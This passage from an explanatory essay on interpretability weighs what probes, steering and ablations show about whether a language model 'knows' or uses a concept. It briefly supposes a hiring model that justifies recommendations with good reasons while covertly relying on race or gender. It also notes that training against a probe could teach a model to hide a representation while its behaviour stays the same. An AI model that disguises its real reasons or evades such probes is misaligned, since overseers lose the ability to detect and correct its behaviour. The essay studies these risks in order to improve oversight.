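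Yetman also has a good analogy for an unread concept. A traveller's map carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller does nothing that depends on the ink. Yetman distinguishes information that plays a role in behaviour from information that a system is merely able to exploit. For example, a network could exploit the information in a dormant backup, but doesn't on inputs where the backup stays dormant.

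### Is stored information enough?

On a more permissive view, a model knows a fact if the fact is stored in it and can be retrieved somehow, whatever the model answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defends a version of this view. Its example is a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives "Olympia" a high probability. The paper counts a fact as retained if the correct answer is among the model's k most probable tokens. By this measure, LLaMA3-8B retained the answers to 17.2% of questions from the DBpedia database for k = 1 and 57.9% for k = 5.

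This measure is too lenient. It counts a token as a match if the token shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. A model could also rank several cities in Washington highly without knowing which one is the capital. Tao and colleagues tried to recover retained answers by preventing models from answering "unsure". On DBpedia's most frequently mentioned entities, this raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy only from 9.8% to 13.6%, so it did not recover most of the answers that the measure had counted as retained.

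The way people talk about each other supports the permissive view. Someone with a name on the tip of their tongue knows the name, although they can't say it. But they can normally recognise it when someone else says it, which is a large part of why we say they know it. The equivalent test for a language model is to show it the answer and ask whether the answer is correct. Finding the answer with a trained probe is more like finding the name in a brain scan of someone who doesn't recognise it.

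### Hidden factual knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared all three ways of finding an answer: generating it, recognising it and reading it from the activations. To do this fairly, they defined knowledge in terms of ranking. Every correct answer to a question forms a pair with every plausible wrong answer, and the degree of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

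The definition works with any method of scoring answers. To measure "external" knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues use scores based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of calling it correct when asked. To measure "internal" knowledge, they use a linear probe on the model's activations after it has processed the question and the answer. If the probe gives a higher K than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

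The table shows their example, in which Gemma-2-9B had to name the manufacturer of the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
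| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in every pair. It is less useful for judging single answers, because even the highest score, for "Volvo Buses", is below 0.5. A researcher who used 0.5 as the threshold for accepting an answer would reject all six, including the two correct ones.

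Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher average K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50) and ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma.

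Asking the model to judge an answer always gave a higher K than using the probability of generating the answer. These models can therefore recognise some answers that they fail to generate, so this knowledge is available to them in the ordinary sense. The gap between the models' own judgements and the probe's is harder to interpret.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never generated it. A stricter definition also excludes questions where the model generated the answer in other words or gave it a probability of 1% or more, which lowers the figure to 7.2%.

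The practical benefit was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the true answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that would require already knowing the true answer.

None of these experiments changed the activations, so they show what information is present but not whether the model uses it. In the Volvo example, the information that the probe finds may have no effect on later computation, or it may reach the output, where a strong association between "B58" and BMW outweighs it.

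### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

The comparison is uneven because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers but did no such training for the external scores. Some of the knowledge may therefore come from the labels.

They kept test questions out of the training data, and for questions about spouses they also removed training questions about people who were answers in the test set. The probe therefore can't simply have memorised the answers. They trained it mostly on questions that the model could answer, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had generated for the same question. Otherwise, a probe can learn to detect whether the model knows the topic rather than which of two answers is right.

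*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) shows that this risk is real. It reports that when a model makes a mistake because of a strong association, its internal processing is nearly the same as when it recalls a fact correctly. The paper concludes that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. BMW is this kind of mistake, so the fact that the probe ranked it below Volvo counts in the probe's favor.

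But a probe can learn what correct answers tend to look like without learning any particular fact. In the Volvo example, preferring answers that share a word with the question would also give a perfect score. The probe could also rely on the form of the answers, because the correct answers in the training data all matched the dataset's official names, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. In the test, the added true answer was the only candidate the model had not generated. A useful control would add official names of other companies or people that the model had also never generated. If the probe still ranked the true answer first, the form of the name could not explain its success.

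Another control is to give the same task to a predictor that has no access to the model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares a probe on a model's own activations with the best external predictor of whether the model is right, using AUC, a ranking score where 1 is perfect:

share of gap closed = (AUC of own probe − AUC of best external predictor) / (1 − AUC of best external predictor)

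If a probe on the model's own activations scores 0.80 and the external predictor scores 0.75, access to the activations closes 20% of the gap between the external predictor and a perfect score. The paper also describes earlier work in which predictors trained on many models' past answers did about as well as probes on the individual model. Gekhman and colleagues report no comparison of this kind, so it is unclear how much of their 40% gap depends on what the tested model has learned.

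The labels are also less likely to supply the answer if the linear model is trained on a different quantity from the one it estimates. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimates statistics more accurately than the language model does in text. The linear model may be able to learn from those examples that, say, richer regions have lower unemployment, even if the language model has stored no unemployment figures. But the paper also describes a method that is more accurate than the text output and uses no labels for the statistic it estimates, so its success is harder to attribute to the labels.

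The evidence for hidden knowledge is good if the term means information about correct answers that is present in a model's activations but not reflected in its output probabilities. The evidence doesn't meet the stricter standards for belief or representation, because nobody has shown that the models use this information.

### Why a claim about use has to name the task

Harding makes every claim about representation relative to a task. A null result then shows that the network doesn't use the information for that task on those inputs. Even within a task, many inputs may not require the concept. For example, knowing whether the subject is singular or plural doesn't help to choose between "walked" and "talked", so a test set full of such choices would show no effect.

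Yetman objects that tying each claim about representation to a single task makes the concept of representation less useful. A map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just how they made one journey. The objection is fair for positive claims. If a concept affects several different tasks in the expected way, saying that the network represents it in general is a better explanation than a separate claim for each task.

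A claim that a network does not use a concept still needs the qualification, because however many tasks show no effect, others remain untested. A single task that depends on the concept is enough to show that the network uses it. For example, the pendulum's energy mattered only to the second output stage that Liao and Cao trained, and Sonnet 4.5's representation of "Spanish" mattered for questions about the language but hardly for continuing a Spanish text. Even a silent representation, which fades before the last layer, may influence a later answer.

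### Detecting a state and controlling behaviour

Whether a null result matters also depends on what someone wants to do with the representation. Detecting a state only requires that the activations correlate with it, so a probe could use a representation that has no effect on the output to detect that a statement is false or that a user is a child. Changing that representation would not make the model more truthful or more careful with children.

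The distinction is especially important when people want to know why a model made a decision. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a company that lets a language model interview job applicants and recommend whom to hire. The model might justify its recommendations with good reasons while relying on race or gender. A probe that finds an applicant's gender in the activations doesn't show that this has happened, since the model may need to track gender to choose the right pronouns. To show that gender affects the recommendation, researchers have to change the applicant's gender in the application or in the activations and measure the effect.

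A detector based on an unread representation also needs regular checks, because the correlation it relies on may depend on features of the original data, as with the truth probes that failed on negated sentences. One of Ding and Zhang's probes for causal direction likewise did much worse on a second benchmark.

Further training could also make a probe of an unread representation unreliable. If the model depends on a representation, making that representation less accurate will usually increase the training loss, so there is some pressure to preserve it. There is no such pressure to preserve an unread representation. The problem would be worse if developers trained the model to lower the probe's reading, because the model could learn to erase or alter the unread representation without changing the behaviour that the probe was supposed to detect.

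### What evidence each claim needs

The table lists four claims that researchers make about a concept, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a null ablation does to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It is decodable | A probe succeeds on new inputs and does better than on control labels and on an untrained network | Nothing |
| It can change the output when injected | Steering within the natural range has the expected effect, and random directions of the same size don't | Nothing, because the output may respond to an added amount without depending on the amount normally present |
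| It is needed on these inputs | A complete and selective removal changes the output more than a comparable random removal | Refutes it, if the removal was complete and the measure sensitive enough |
| It plays this role | Changing the concept affects later components and the output in the ways that the proposed role predicts | Weakens it, but doesn't refute it until the researcher has ruled out backups |

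Evidence that a component plays a role has to be specific. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation the component is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect, which downstream quantities should change, and which should stay about the same. A component can also play a role without being needed, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do.

The word "knows" isn't tied to one kind of evidence. On the permissive view, being able to decode the information from the model's activations is almost enough. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria require evidence that the model uses the representation, as well as accuracy, coherence and uniformity. A researcher who writes that a model "knows" something should therefore say which kind of evidence they have.

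Suppose a company has a language model sort customers' messages into urgent and non-urgent. A probe at layer 12 detects whether the customer is angry with 91% accuracy on new messages. Guessing scores 50%, a classifier that only counts words scores 74%, and the same probe on an untrained copy of the model scores 70%. Anger is therefore decodable at layer 12, and more accurately than from word counts alone.

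Researchers then change "angry" to "calm" in the activations and use a separate validation probe to confirm that the change is 96% complete. The average margin in favour of "urgent" is 3.0 logits, and they decided in advance to treat any change under 0.15 as negligible. The margin falls by 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.10). When they repeat the test while holding possible backup components at the outputs they had before the change, it falls by 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13). Adding a normal amount of the anger direction to the activations for calm messages raises the margin by only 0.02, no more than adding a random direction does.

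For sorting these messages, the evidence supports only the claim that anger is decodable. The model doesn't need the concept for this task, injecting a normal amount of it has no noticeable effect, and there is no sign that a backup compensates when the concept is removed.

When the company also has the model write replies, changing "angry" to "calm" reduces the share that contain an apology from 82% to 31%, while a random change of the same size reduces it only to 80%. The concept is therefore needed for this task. To claim that it plays a particular role, such as triggering apologies, the researchers would have to find the components that respond to it and show that other features of the replies, such as length, stay about the same.

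The company can use the probe to find angry customers, but only for the kinds of message it has tested the probe on. On sarcastic messages, for example, accuracy might be only 63%. If the model marks angry customers' messages as urgent too often, removing this direction won't help. The cause may be something that often accompanies anger, such as capital letters or exclamation marks.
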